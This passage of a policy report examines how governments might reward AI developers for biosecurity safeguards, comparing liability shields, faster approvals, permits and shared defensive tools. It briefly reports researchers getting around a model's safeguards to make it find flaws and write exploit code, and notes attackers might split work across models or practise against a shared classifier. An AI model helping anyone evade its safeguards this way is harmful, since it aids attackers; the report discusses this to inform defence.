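| Price-Anderson Act (1957) | A limit on liability for each accident | A reactor license, insurance and a promise to help pay for other owners' accidents | Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) | Insurers, then all reactor owners |

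### The SAFETY Act and the Las Vegas shooting

The SAFETY Act is the closest precedent for AI and biosecurity, because it covers attacks that someone else commits and a company fails to prevent. A company applies to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) for approval of an anti-terrorism product or service, such as a scanner or a team of guards.

The lower level of approval is designation. According to DHS's *Benefits To Your Company*, people who sue a designated seller after a terrorist attack must do so in federal court, can't get punitive damages, and can't collect more than the insurance DHS required the seller to carry. A designation usually lasts five years, and the seller can renew it. The higher level, certification, also lets the seller use the government contractor defense, which courts developed for companies that built what the government had specified. Inside Government Contracts'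 *OSAI Issues Guidance on the Government Contractor Defense for Certified Anti-Terror Technologies* (2015) calls this defense the Act's most significant protection.

The insurance requirement means victims can expect at least some money. But FindLaw's *SAFETY Act Provides Sweeping Liability Limitations for Qualified Anti-Terrorism Products and Services* explains that DHS can't demand more insurance than is reasonably available, so the limit on a victim's claim depends partly on how much coverage insurers will sell.

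A similar rule for AI would have much the same effect as the cap on damages in the worked example. The first safeguard would be worth adopting, but the developer would have little reason to add the second.

GTS Coalition's *SAFETY Act Fact Sheet* (2012) lists the seven criteria DHS weighs when deciding whether to designate a technology for liability protection. They include whether the technology works and whether there is a "substantial likelihood" that nobody will deploy it without the protection. An AI law could usefully copy the deployment criterion, because it would exclude safeguards that developers have already adopted without a shield, such as Anthropic's classifiers.

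Nobody tested the Act in court for 15 years. On October 1, 2017, a gunman in a suite at the Mandalay Bay hotel in Las Vegas fired on an outdoor concert, killing 58 people and injuring more than 850. MGM Resorts owned both the hotel and the concert site. Victims accused the company of failing to protect the audience. According to Courthouse News, they pointed out that the gunman had spent several days collecting weapons in his suite.

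In 2018 MGM sued victims of the Las Vegas shooting, though it asked them for no money. Meetings Today's *MGM and Las Vegas Shooting Victims Reach Settlement* quotes a statement in which MGM claimed that it was only trying to move the cases to federal court. But its complaint also argued that the SAFETY Act freed it from liability. DHS had certified the concert's security contractor, Contemporary Services Corporation, and Snopes reports that MGM considered the contractor the liable party under the Act. On that reading, victims could have collected only from the contractor, whose liability the Act limits.

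The argument had two weaknesses. ABA Journal's *MGM Resorts uses an obscure law to sue Las Vegas mass shooting* noted that DHS had certified the contractor, not MGM, and had not designated the shooting a terrorist attack. Brian Finch, a lawyer who told the journal the suit was the Act's first test, thought MGM was stretching the law too far.

The dispute ended in a settlement. AP's *Court OK's $800M Settlement For MGM Resorts, Las Vegas Victims* (2020) reported that a Nevada judge approved a payment of $800 million to about 4,400 relatives and victims on September 30, 2020. MGM admitted no liability. Its insurers paid $751 million and MGM paid $49 million, according to JURIST's *MGM Resorts reach settlement with Las Vegas shooting victims* (2020).

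A settlement sets no precedent, so other companies can't learn from it how broadly the Act applies. But this one shows that a company may pay a great deal for a stranger's crime without losing a trial, which is a reason not to set q, the chance that a developer has to pay, too low. It also shows how insurance can weaken the threat of a lawsuit. MGM paid only about 6% of the settlement, so much of the pressure on a company like MGM to take more care has to come from insurers charging higher premiums or setting stricter terms.

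An AI shield would raise the same questions about who and what it covers. If a software company built a laboratory assistant on a certified developer's model, and an attacker misused the assistant, the software company would surely claim the developer's protection. A legislature should decide in advance whether the shield covers such companies. Requiring an official finding of terrorism would also be a problem in biology, because investigators may take months to determine whether an outbreak was natural, an accident or an attack.

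The SAFETY Act also differs from the AI proposals in what it protects. The certified company in Las Vegas supplied guards, while an AI developer whose model helped an attacker would have supplied part of the means of attack. Software for screening DNA orders fits the Act's purpose much better than a frontier model does, because the company selling it protects the public from a danger it did not create.

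### Two funds for injured patients

The Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness (PREP) Act gives companies broader protection. During a declared health emergency, people can't sue the makers of the vaccines, drugs and devices that the declaration covers, except for willful misconduct. Injured people can instead apply for compensation from a federal fund, the Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program.

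Few people who file claims for compensation are paid. HRSA's *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026), from the federal health agency that runs the program, lists 14,760 claims filed by June 1, 2026. The agency had decided 8,004 of them, found 149 eligible and paid 90. It had denied the other 7,855, mostly because claimants had not sent the required medical records (3,081) or had missed the one-year deadline (2,673). It denied only 1,682 because the evidence was too weak or the person had not suffered a covered injury.

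Many claimants may have had illnesses that the product did not cause, so the low success rate doesn't prove that the fund treated people unfairly. But in about 79% of the denials, the agency never decided whether the product had harmed the person. Some payments were also very small. HRSA (2025) lists one of $30.93 to a person with Guillain-Barré syndrome, a serious nerve disorder.

The fund was also unprepared for a large emergency. It received 491 claims in its first decade, then 13,333 COVID-19 claims, according to MedPage Today's *Vaccine Injury Claims Spiked During COVID* (2024). GAO's *COVID-19* reported that the agency had decided only a quarter of all claims by June 2024. Two years later, the agency had decided just over half. A biological attack could bring a similar surge.

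The older program for routine vaccines has a far better record. Congress created it in 1986 because it feared that lawsuits would cause vaccine shortages, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Vaccine Injury Compensation Program and the Office of Special Masters* (2026). Anyone seeking more than $1,000 for an injury from a covered vaccine must first file a petition against the government, which a specialist judge called a special master decides. Petitioners don't have to show that the manufacturer did anything wrong. They keep the right to sue the manufacturer only if they reject the result, and even then the law generally bars claims over unavoidable side effects.

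By August 1, 2026, people had filed about 30,100 petitions, according to HRSA's *Data & Statistics* (2026). The program had compensated 13,310 and dismissed 13,360. It had paid $5.67 billion in total, including lawyers' fees. Petitioners received $5.02 billion of that, an average of about $378,000 per award.

About half of the decided vaccine petitions succeeded, compared with fewer than 2% of the decided claims to the emergency fund. The two programs deal with different products and claimants, but their rules probably explain much of the gap. A vaccine petitioner has to show only that the vaccine more likely than not caused the injury, and doesn't have to prove causation if the injury appears on an official table and began within the listed time. The emergency fund requires "compelling, reliable, valid, medical and scientific evidence" of a direct link, unless the injury meets the requirements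 of the fund's own table. The vaccine program also pays the legal fees of petitioners who lose, if they had a reasonable case and filed it in good faith.

Even the vaccine program takes two to three years on average to decide a petition. The law limits it to eight special masters, and more than 3,400 petitions were waiting in September 2025.

A tax of $0.75 on each vaccine dose funds the program. The tax is the same no matter how safe the vaccine is, so it gives manufacturers no reason to make a safer one. However, it provides a steady income, which suits injuries that are rare but regular. Between 2006 and 2024, the program compensated about two people for every million doses distributed (HRSA rounds this to one in its summary).

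A compensation fund for AI-enabled biological attacks would have to prepare for one very large payout that might never be needed, because attacks would not happen at a regular rate. The National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program pays $250,000 for a death. At that rate, 10,000 deaths would cost $2.5 billion, about half of what the program has paid petitioners since it began.

### Nuclear insurance

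The Price-Anderson Act deals with that kind of risk. Reactor owners must carry the most liability insurance they can buy, currently $500 million per site. If damage from an accident exceeds that, the owners of all 95 covered reactors share the excess, paying up to about $158 million per reactor. Including a possible 5% surcharge, the two layers provide about $16.3 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025). The industry's liability for the accident stops there, and Congress would decide whether to pay victims more.

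In return, the owners give up most of their legal defenses after a severe release of radiation. Victims get an easier case and a source of money in exchange for a limit on what they can collect. Under Ball's plan for AI, victims of misuse would lose their claims against a careless developer and get nothing in exchange. The nuclear insurance also covers accidents that thieves or saboteurs cause, so the owner's insurers can't use someone else's crime as a reason not to pay.

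No American nuclear accident has come close to the liability limit. Three Mile Island, a partial meltdown in Pennsylvania in 1979, cost insurers about $71 million in claims and legal expenses, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. The insurers quickly advanced living expenses to families who had left the area, although the last lawsuits continued until 2003. But public damages from the 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan have exceeded $90 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service. The limit for a similar accident at three American reactors would be $47.8 billion.

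The limit works as a subsidy because owners don't have to insure against liability above it. Estimates of the subsidy's size vary widely. In *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit*, Dubin and Rothwell (1990) used the premiums that owners paid for basic insurance to estimate the price of full coverage. They put the subsidy at $60 million per reactor per year before 1982, and at $22 million after Congress raised the limit in 1988. In a comment with the same title, Heyes and Liston-Heyes (1998) argued that Dubin and Rothwell had misread the insurance contracts and overstated the subsidy by a factor of four to ten. That would reduce the later figure to between $2.2 million and $5.5 million.

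The Congressional Budget Office's *Results and Implications of the Analysis*, written when the liability limit was about $10 billion, used government studies of how likely accidents are and how much damage they might do. It estimated a subsidy of only $600,000 per reactor per year, less than 1% of the cost of electricity from a new plant. The published numbers describe a $500 billion accident happening three times in 100 million years, which averages $15,000 a year and so doesn't explain the $600,000 estimate. The office warns against treating its estimate as precise, and adds that even a figure ten times higher would raise the cost of electricity by only 1%.

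Anthony Heyes, who co-wrote the 1998 correction, wrote in the magazine Regulation (2002) that his estimate was unreliable too. The method assumes that insurers know the true chance of a disaster and set their prices accordingly, but he thinks nobody knows it. He added that the industry must consider the subsidy valuable, or it would not spend so much time and money to get the Act renewed.

A legislature that limited AI developers' liability would know even less about how much that protection was worth. Reactor owners have decades of operating experience and detailed engineering studies of how a reactor can fail, but nobody has comparable evidence about the chance that a frontier model will help someone start an epidemic.

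The Act also shows that a temporary shield can last for decades. Lawmakers intended it to last ten years, while the industry was young. The law required the NRC to report to Congress in 2021 on whether to continue or change it, based on current knowledge of nuclear safety and how much private insurance was available. Congress later extended it for another 40 years, to the end of 2065. An end date would give lawmakers a chance to reconsider an AI shield, but the protected companies would have a strong reason to lobby for renewal.

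### Shields on top of licenses

Vaccine makers need a license from the FDA, which decides whether a vaccine is safe and effective enough to sell. Reactor owners need one from the NRC, which decides whether a company may build and run a reactor. Congress could limit lawsuits in these industries with less risk to the public because a regulator had already examined the product and could take a vaccine off the market or shut down a reactor.

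The PREP Act is broadly similar, although in an emergency the FDA may authorize a product on less evidence than it normally requires. Under the SAFETY Act, by contrast, a company can provide guards or sell scanners without DHS's approval and needs it only to get the liability protection, so for many products DHS's review may be the main official check.

Three of the four shields therefore usually depend on a separate safety decision. The exception is the shield most like the proposals for AI. No American law requires a license to release a frontier model. If a developer chose to seek a certificate, the certifier's review would have to provide the safety check that licensing provides in the other industries, and a developer that expected to fail the review could release its model without a certificate.

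A mistaken approval could also do more damage in AI. If DHS certifies a scanner that misses weapons, the public has a worse defense than it thought, whereas an approved model with weak safeguards may give attackers an ability they didn't have before. That is a good reason to require stronger checks than the SAFETY Act does, or to offer a weaker shield.

Compulsory audits, like those in the Illinois law, could provide part of the missing basis for a liability shield. But an audit of whether a company follows its own safety framework is a much weaker basis than a regulator's decision that a product is safe enough to use.

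### Did the shields improve safety?

None of the studies and agency figures above shows that a shield improved safety. The data on the vaccine and emergency programs cover claims and payments, so they can't show whether manufacturers took more or less care than they would have if injured people could sue them freely.

Economists have given nuclear power the most attention, but in 2002 Heyes found "little or no hard empirical results" on how the industry's liability limit affected safety. He expected the limit to make plant owners somewhat less careful, since they would not have to pay for the worst accidents. He thought this effect might be limited because owners would lose their own plants in a serious accident and inspectors might not let them neglect safety.

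The risk of losing its own product and the threat of federal inspection would both restrain an AI developer less than they restrain a nuclear operator. A model that had helped an attacker would still work, although the company might have to withdraw it and its reputation would be badly damaged. No federal inspector checks a frontier developer's safeguards as the NRC checks a reactor.

Heyes also quotes from a 1990s Canadian court case over a similar liability limit. The economist Ralph Winter testified that the utility Ontario Hydro still had some choice over safety despite regulation, and that it looked for cheaper alternatives to spending more on safety. He concluded that the limit made an accident more likely, but could not say whether the increase was 13% or 35%. His reasoning is plausible, but it rests on how companies usually behave, not on measurements of accidents.

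Limited evidence points the other way. AIER (2026), a free-market research institute, says that utilities began sharing best practices after Three Mile Island, and that this has proved effective for safety and reliability. The Price-Anderson Act may have encouraged them to do so, because it makes every owner help pay for a large accident at anyone else's plant. But the utilities also had other reasons to cooperate, since orders for new reactors stopped the year of the accident and another accident might have ended the industry. AIER credits the cooperation, not the limit on liability, for the results.

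The evidence that liability shields keep suppliers in business is somewhat better. The Congressional Research Service calls liability limits "crucial" to establishing commercial nuclear power in the 1950s, and the industry still considers them essential for new reactors. But this evidence is partly a judgment about what investors would have done without the limits.

Frontier AI has no comparable shortage of suppliers. OpenAI, Anthropic and their competitors sell their models without a liability shield, and investors are giving them enormous sums to build more. The precedents are more relevant to products that companies might not offer for fear of lawsuits, such as a model with fewer restrictions for vetted vaccine researchers, or DNA-screening software from a small company that one large claim could put out of business.

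## Which approvals could be made faster in return for safeguards?

Unlike a liability shield, faster approval leaves victims free to sue, and an agency can sometimes offer it without a new law. Developers in the United States don't need a license to release a frontier model, so there is no release approval to speed up. But they might want officials to act sooner in other areas. Officials test some models before release, approve medicines that AI helps discover, issue permits for data centers, and check whether companies are following the rules.

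### What a month is worth

Suppose a developer earns $50 billion a year and a new model would raise that by 5%, or $2.5 billion a year. Releasing the model a month earlier would bring in about $208 million.

That figure is revenue, out of which the developer has to pay to run the model. In the worked example, a developer that victims could still sue needed an extra benefit of just over $40 million a year to adopt the $100 million safeguard. Gaining one month a year would be enough if the developer kept at least 20 cents of each extra dollar of revenue. The month could be worth more if a rival was about to launch a similar product.

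A company with sales of $100 million would gain only about $417,000 in revenue from the same month, and a university laboratory that gives its model away would gain nothing. Faster approval, like protection from lawsuits, mainly attracts large companies.

### Voluntary tests before release

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order that invites developers to show the government their most capable models early. The National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide which models qualify. Participating developers give the government access for up to 30 days before they plan to share the model with other trusted partners, whom the government helps choose. An earlier draft had a 90-day window, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

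The order does not authorize any compulsory license or clearance for new models, so under its terms a developer in a hurry can skip the tests. But ten days after Trump signed it, the government showed that it had another way to keep a model off the market.

### The restriction of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and its less restricted version, Mythos 5, on June 9. On the afternoon of June 12, it received an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States and those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the directive gave no details of the security concern. SecureBio cites a report that the company had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality that quickly, so it turned off both models for everyone.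 Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the directive.

The concern was cybersecurity. Researchers at Amazon had got around Fable 5's safeguards and made it identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models could find the same flaws, and that every model the company tried could write the same code. Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and access returned the next day. Fortune (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed the change.

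In less than three weeks, the government had in effect traded permission to sell a model for a safeguard. This worked because a 19-day shutdown would, on the assumptions above, cost a developer about $130 million in revenue.

But the episode is a poor model for a reward, because Anthropic had already done much of what a government would want to encourage. It had spent weeks before the launch testing Fable 5's safeguards with the US government and the UK's AI Security Institute, and it says they were the strongest it had ever used. This did not protect it from a sudden ban. The new classifier also blocks harmless coding requests more often, to stop something that other companies' models would apparently still do. Most of this is Anthropic's account, and officials may have had reasons they did not share. Still, another developer could reasonably conclude that cooperating with the government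 doesn't reduce the commercial risk of a release.

### What could the government promise?

OpenAI had a gentler version of the same experience. In late June, officials asked it to offer its next model, GPT-5.6, only to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI agreed, but in *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* it objected to making such a process the long-term default. The limited release lasted about two weeks. When it ended, a White House official denied that the government had given OpenAI a "green light" and said the company did not need one, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

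The official was right about the order, but developers have to plan for what the government might do. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) suggests that developers probably comply because resisting would be worse for them. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the result a "de facto" licensing system.

If so, the most valuable thing the government could offer is certainty. It could promise a written decision within 30 days to a developer that meets stated biosecurity conditions, and agree not to restrict the model afterwards without new evidence of danger. The developer could then book advertising, sign contracts and reserve computing power for a known date. The June order doesn't offer this. It limits how long the government has the model before its partners do, but it sets no deadline for any decision and gives developers no rights they could enforce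 in court.

Outsiders also cannot find out what the conditions are. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported in August that only companies that might take part would see the testing framework. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that it was still unpublished in September. A start-up deciding whether to spend money on safeguards therefore does not know what the government wants, though OpenAI may. De Mooy points out that the government has long published thresholds for export rules, such as the length of encryption keys, while keeping its assessment methods secret. It should be possible to do the same for AI, although a threshold for biology would be much harder to write than a key length.

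The larger problem for biosecurity is that the order never mentions biology. The NSA's tests measure a model's "advanced cyber capabilities", so a model that was unusually good at virology but mediocre at hacking would not qualify for the process. Adding biological tests would therefore be a necessary first step, and the administration could take it without Congress.

Congress might also require licenses for advanced models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, December 2026) describes three proposals that would let a new regulator in the Commerce Department block dangerous models. One of them, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require approval before any advanced model's release. If it passed, developers would face a formal wait that the regulator could shorten in return for safeguards. But the regulator could make basic safeguards a condition of approval, and would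 then need to offer faster approval only for safeguards beyond those.

### A shorter queue for biological tests

Developers can also lose time because CAISI, the government's testing center, has too few people to test every model quickly. A company waiting for a test must either delay its product or release it untested and accept a greater legal risk. Hopkins and colleagues propose accredited private testers partly for this reason.

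The government's capacity has not grown much since they wrote that. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) reports that the center had a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and no permanent leader. (The administration has renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.) Its test results may also carry little weight. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the center seems to have tested Fable 5 days before the shutdown, but its findings had little influence on the decision.

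Accredited private testers would reduce the wait for results without making the tests shorter. If the center can test two models at a time, each test takes three weeks, and eight models arrive together, the last two developers wait nine weeks for their tests to begin and get their results after twelve. If private testers took six of the models and tested them at the same time as the center tested its two, all eight developers would have results in three weeks.

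The testers would need very strong security. NIST (2026) says that developers often give the center versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed. A thief who stole one of these from a small testing firm could use the model's full abilities without having to get around safeguards. Accreditation would therefore have to cover the testers' security as well as their knowledge of biology, which might limit how many firms could qualify.

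Faster testing, however, rewards safeguards only if developers without them have to wait for a test before releasing a model. If every developer can hire a private tester, those without safeguards benefit just as much. The government could reserve the quick route for developers that meet its conditions and leave the rest to wait for CAISI. But while testing remains voluntary, a careless developer can release its model untested instead of waiting, which is worse for the public than a slow test.

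Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reports that White House advisers, including the venture capitalist David Sacks, have warned that overzealous testing could slow deployment and hinder innovation. This concern is a better argument for adding testers than for reducing testing.

### Vouchers for medicines

Faster approval is a much clearer reward for medicines, because a company can't sell a new drug in the United States without the FDA's approval. Since 2007 Congress has used faster review to reward work that the market neglects. A company that wins approval for a drug against certain tropical diseases gets a priority review voucher, which it can use on any other drug. The FDA then aims to decide on that drug in six months instead of ten. Congress later added vouchers for rare childhood diseases and for medical countermeasures, meaning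 drugs and vaccines against threats such as anthrax.

The company can also sell its voucher. The first one sold for $67.5 million in 2014, and the price reached $350 million a year later. Most since then have sold for between $80 million and $200 million. The tropical disease program has no end date. The childhood disease program lapsed in December 2024, and Congress revived it in early 2026. The program for new countermeasures, the one closest to biosecurity, expired in October 2023, and the FDA stopped awarding vouchers under it.

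None of these programs rewards an AI developer for safeguards. If a drug company uses Claude to help find a tropical medicine, the drug company gets the voucher, while Anthropic pays for the classifiers. Only in a few cases would the same owner get the voucher and pay for the safeguards. One is Alphabet, which owns both Google DeepMind and the drug discovery company Isomorphic Labs.

Because vouchers can be sold, Congress could create one for AI safeguards. A developer that maintained the required safeguards for a year would receive a voucher and sell it to a drug company. If it sold for $100 million, the voucher would cover the full cost of the safeguard in the worked example. Even an academic laboratory with no products could use this reward, though it could not use an earlier release date or a liability shield.

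The voucher would cost the Treasury little, but FDA reviewers would have to rush their review of a drug that might not be medically urgent, and other work could suffer. Each new voucher would also lower the price of the others, weakening the incentive to develop tropical medicines. A $100 million cash grant would have the same effect on the developer, and the public could see what it was spending. The voucher's main attraction is that a legislature might agree to it when it would not agree to the grant.

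In June 2025 the FDA announced a different kind of voucher, the Commissioner's National Priority Voucher. It promises a decision in one or two months for drugs that serve national priorities, such as responding to a health crisis or making more medicines in the United States. A company can't sell this voucher, so it would be useless to an AI developer with no drug of its own. The program also depends on the agency's discretion, and a later commissioner could end it, so a developer would be unwise to commit to years of spending on safeguards in exchange for a voucher.

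### Permits for data centers

For six months in 2025, the United States tied faster permits to the safety of AI models. On January 14, in his last week in office, President Biden signed Executive Order 14141, which told the Defense and Energy Departments to lease federal land to companies for large AI data centers and to speed up the permits. In return, the companies would have to secure their sites and help assess the national security implications of the models they developed there. Harris (2025), in *Statement by Vice President Harris*, presented the order as a way to keep America's competitive advantage while protecting its security.

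President Trump revoked it on July 23, 2025, in an order on data-center permits. Arnold & Porter's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) lists that order among three he signed with his national AI plan. The new order kept the emphasis on speed but left out the conditions on models. Six months was too short to learn whether any developer would change its behavior to get a site.

Offering faster data center approvals in return for safeguards has some merit. Developers badly want more computing power, so saving months on a data center could be worth more to them than saving months on a single model release. If the data center is on federal land, the government also has a clear reason to ask how well the company will protect the model weights stored there. Its reason to ask which virology questions the model refuses is less obvious, although a lease could include terms on that too.

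Trading faster permits for safeguards is difficult because a company gets its permit long before it trains a model in the building. Once the building is running, the government can no longer threaten delay, so it would have to write the safeguards into a lease or contract that it could still enforce years later. It is hard to imagine the government evicting a tenant from a data center worth billions of dollars over a weak classifier, so smaller penalties in the lease would be more believable.

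The company that builds a data center may not be the one that develops the model. OpenAI, for example, relies heavily on computing power from other companies. A permit condition would therefore miss the developer unless the builder had to pass it on to the companies that use the data center. A federal permit also doesn't shorten the wait for a grid connection or local approval, which may be what is delaying the project.

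### Lighter supervision

The European Union rewards developers with simpler supervision instead of an earlier release. Its AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the developers whose models pose the greatest risks must assess and reduce those risks. In July 2025, independent experts gave the European Commission a code of practice that describes one way to do this. Its safety and security chapter lists four types of risk that signatories must always consider, one of which is chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk.

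Developers must comply with the Act, and they can show that they do by voluntarily signing the code and following it. Those that don't sign must show compliance in some other way, and the Commission has said that they can expect more requests for information. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. Meta refused, and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security.

This is probably the best-designed reward of the four, because it cannot replace the safeguards. A signatory still has all its duties and can still be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with revenue of $50 billion could be fined up to $1.5 billion. The code saves signatories lawyers' time and reduces some of their uncertainty about what the Act requires. Regulators also save time, because they can compare many companies against one document.

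The reward is also small, and Meta's refusal shows that a large company can turn it down. Most of the companies that signed already had safety frameworks, so it is hard to tell how many safeguards the code has added. Its effect is clearest in the case of xAI, which rejected the chapters on copyright and transparency but accepted the safety chapter, perhaps because it required little that xAI wasn't already planning to do.

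In the United States, the SANDBOX Act, which Senator Ted Cruz introduced in September 2025, would go further by letting companies ask for waivers from federal regulations that stand in the way of an AI product. A company would have to describe the risks and how it planned to limit them. Each waiver would last two years, and the company could renew it for up to ten years in total.

The bill's waivers would do little to persuade a frontier developer to adopt biosecurity safeguards, since hardly any federal regulations apply to the release of its models. A company that wanted to sell an AI medical device or run an automated laboratory would have more to gain. Congress could make biosecurity safeguards a condition of the waivers. It would also need to exclude biosecurity rules from them, or a company might promise to reduce a danger and in return be excused from a rule meant to prevent that same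 danger.

### Does a faster decision mean a worse one?

A government can speed up a decision by moving a developer to the front of the queue or hiring more testers, neither of which changes what the testers look at. It can also set a short deadline, but that may make them stop before they have finished.

Drug approvals provide the best-known evidence that this happens. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees to hire more reviewers, and in return the agency accepted target dates for its decisions. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that the agency then approved many drugs in the last weeks before those dates. Drugs approved in the two months before their deadlines had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons, compared with drugs approved at other times.

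Withdrawals are rare, so the estimate is very imprecise, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 27.8. FDA staff also disputed the paper's data and argued that the agency's own records did not support the result. Carpenter and his colleagues defended the paper, and *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, which he wrote with a different team in 2012, again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline. Even if the pattern is real, deadlines may not be the whole cause, because reviewers probably finish the easy cases early and leave the more doubtful drugs for the final weeks.

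The evidence justifies some caution, particularly about promising to review a drug in one or two months, but it doesn't show that all fast reviews are dangerous. The same 1992 law paid for more reviewers, and a drug whose review starts sooner can still get a full examination.

AI developers could pay for faster testing in the same way. A $10 million fee would equal CAISI's yearly budget. A developer that kept 20 cents of each extra dollar of revenue would earn the fee back if it brought a release forward by about a week. The testing center should receive the fee whether or not a model passes, so that its income doesn't depend on approving models.

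More money can't shorten every test, though. A government that promised an answer within 30 days could not run an eight-week laboratory trial, like the one by Hong and colleagues, on the finished model, so it would have to rely on written tests. A developer that wanted both a quick release and a laboratory trial would have to give an earlier version of the model to evaluators, who would then have to check that the final version was no more dangerous.

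## What can shared defensive tools offer to developers?

A shared defensive tool can reward developers for adopting safeguards only if a government can withhold it from developers that refuse. A government cannot withhold some of the most useful tools. An early warning of an outbreak, for example, is what economists call a public good, because it protects everyone, including companies that did not help pay for it.

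| Shared tool | Can a government keep careless developers out? | What a developer saves by not building it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Screening of DNA orders | No | Nothing directly, because DNA suppliers do the screening |
| Early detection of outbreaks | No | Nothing directly |
| Common test sets | Yes | Experts' time spent writing and replacing questions |
| Misuse classifiers | Yes | The work of collecting examples and training the program |
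| Threat reports | Yes | Investigators' time |
| Government expertise | Yes | Specialists and secret knowledge that it may be unable to buy |

Early detection usually means looking for unusual genetic material in wastewater or patients' samples. It could save many lives, but it might not save a developer any money. In the worked example, an attack does $500 billion of damage and the developer can pay at most $50 billion. If early detection halved the damage, a developer that lost in court would still have to pay the full $50 billion. The developer would save money only in a smaller outbreak. For example, if early detection cut the damage from $20 billion to $10 billion and the developer had a 30% chance of having to pay, it would save $3 billion on average.

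### Tests, classifiers and warnings

For a common test set, one organization hires biologists to write the questions, keeps the questions secret and replaces them as models improve. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* recommends that CAISI start with the worst outcomes, work out which abilities could lead to them, and build tests for those abilities. Shared tests would help start-ups, and would help the makers of biological design tools even more, since they need different tests.

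Sharing a classifier would also help small developers most. Suppose a good biological classifier costs $5 million a year to develop, and running it adds 5% to the cost of running a model, roughly what Amodei reported for some of Anthropic's models. Getting the classifier free instead of developing its own would cut a company's annual cost from $105 million to $100 million if it spends $2 billion a year running its models, and from $5.5 million to $500,000 if it spends $10 million. Liability shields and faster approvals mainly attract large companies, so shared tools could reach developers that those rewards don't. But the large developer in the worked example would not adopt the $100 million safeguard just because the software was free, since most of the cost is computing.

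If every developer uses the same classifier, a trick that gets past it at one company will work at all of them, and an attacker with a copy could practice in private. It may be safer for developers to share training examples and each build their own classifier from them.

A classifier trained on conversations is no use for a tool that produces protein sequences. The tool's host could instead run its designs through the software that DNA suppliers use to check orders, and some of that software is free. But if a laboratory publishes its model's weights, users can skip that check.

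Threat reports let developers warn each other about dangerous users and new ways around safeguards. The suspect in the Tumbler Ridge shooting opened a second ChatGPT account after OpenAI closed her first, and she could just as easily have gone to another company. An attacker could also split a project among several companies' models so that no company sees enough to worry about. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad and colleagues, 2026), from the biosecurity nonprofit Sentinel Bio, favors combining signs of misuse from different points in the supply chain and passing them to the police. But a mistaken threat report could cut an honest virologist off from every leading model at once.

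Governments can offer expertise that companies can't easily buy. They know things about weapons that they can't publish, and they can sometimes do research that would get a company into legal trouble. An official could tell a developer that a certain answer is dangerous without explaining why. How much governments can help depends on their budgets. The British government has put £360 million into its AI Security Institute, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), while its American counterpart, CAISI, has far less to spend.

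A government could reserve all four tools for developers with good safeguards, but withholding them can put the public at risk, so conditions that protect the tools themselves are easier to justify. Test questions and threat reports contain information that attackers would want, so a government could reasonably require members to store them securely, vet the staff who see them and act on the warnings. These requirements would improve security at the companies that joined, but would not make them pay for expensive classifiers.

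### Trusted access

In a trusted-access program, a developer gives vetted users capabilities that it withholds from the public. This makes safeguards less costly in lost business.

Developers could share the work of vetting scientists, which is the expensive part of restricting access to a model. If five developers each spend $200 per scientist to check the same 10,000 people, they spend $10 million in total. A common register would cost $2 million. It would also be a well-targeted reward, because only developers that restrict their models have a use for a list of trusted people. The main risk is that one stolen identity or mistaken approval could give the wrong person access to every member's model, so the register would need better checks than a single company might make.

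Through its biological defense program, Rosalind Biodefense, OpenAI will give a new British laboratory trusted access to its most capable relevant models. The best-known precedent is in cybersecurity, where Anthropic gave selected defenders early access to Claude Mythos earlier in 2026 so that they could find and repair flaws in their software before attackers had similar tools. The Star reports that Britain's AI Security Institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive the model for safety testing. The institute published its findings six days after Anthropic announced Mythos, and security experts cited them widely.

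A short head start is valuable in cybersecurity because defenders can repair software quickly. In October 2026, governments and companies hurried to fix two serious flaws that AI had helped to find. The British government took some websites offline as a precaution because of flaws in PHP, a common programming language. Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns* reported no successful attacks using those flaws.

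Biological defenses take longer. A model might design a promising vaccine in a day, but people still have to test it, manufacture it and give it to millions of patients. If SecureBio is right that open models are only about four months behind closed ones, early access would not give vaccine makers enough time. They would need continuing access to the best models, as well as laboratories and factories that can use the results.

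### The UK AI Biosecurity Lab

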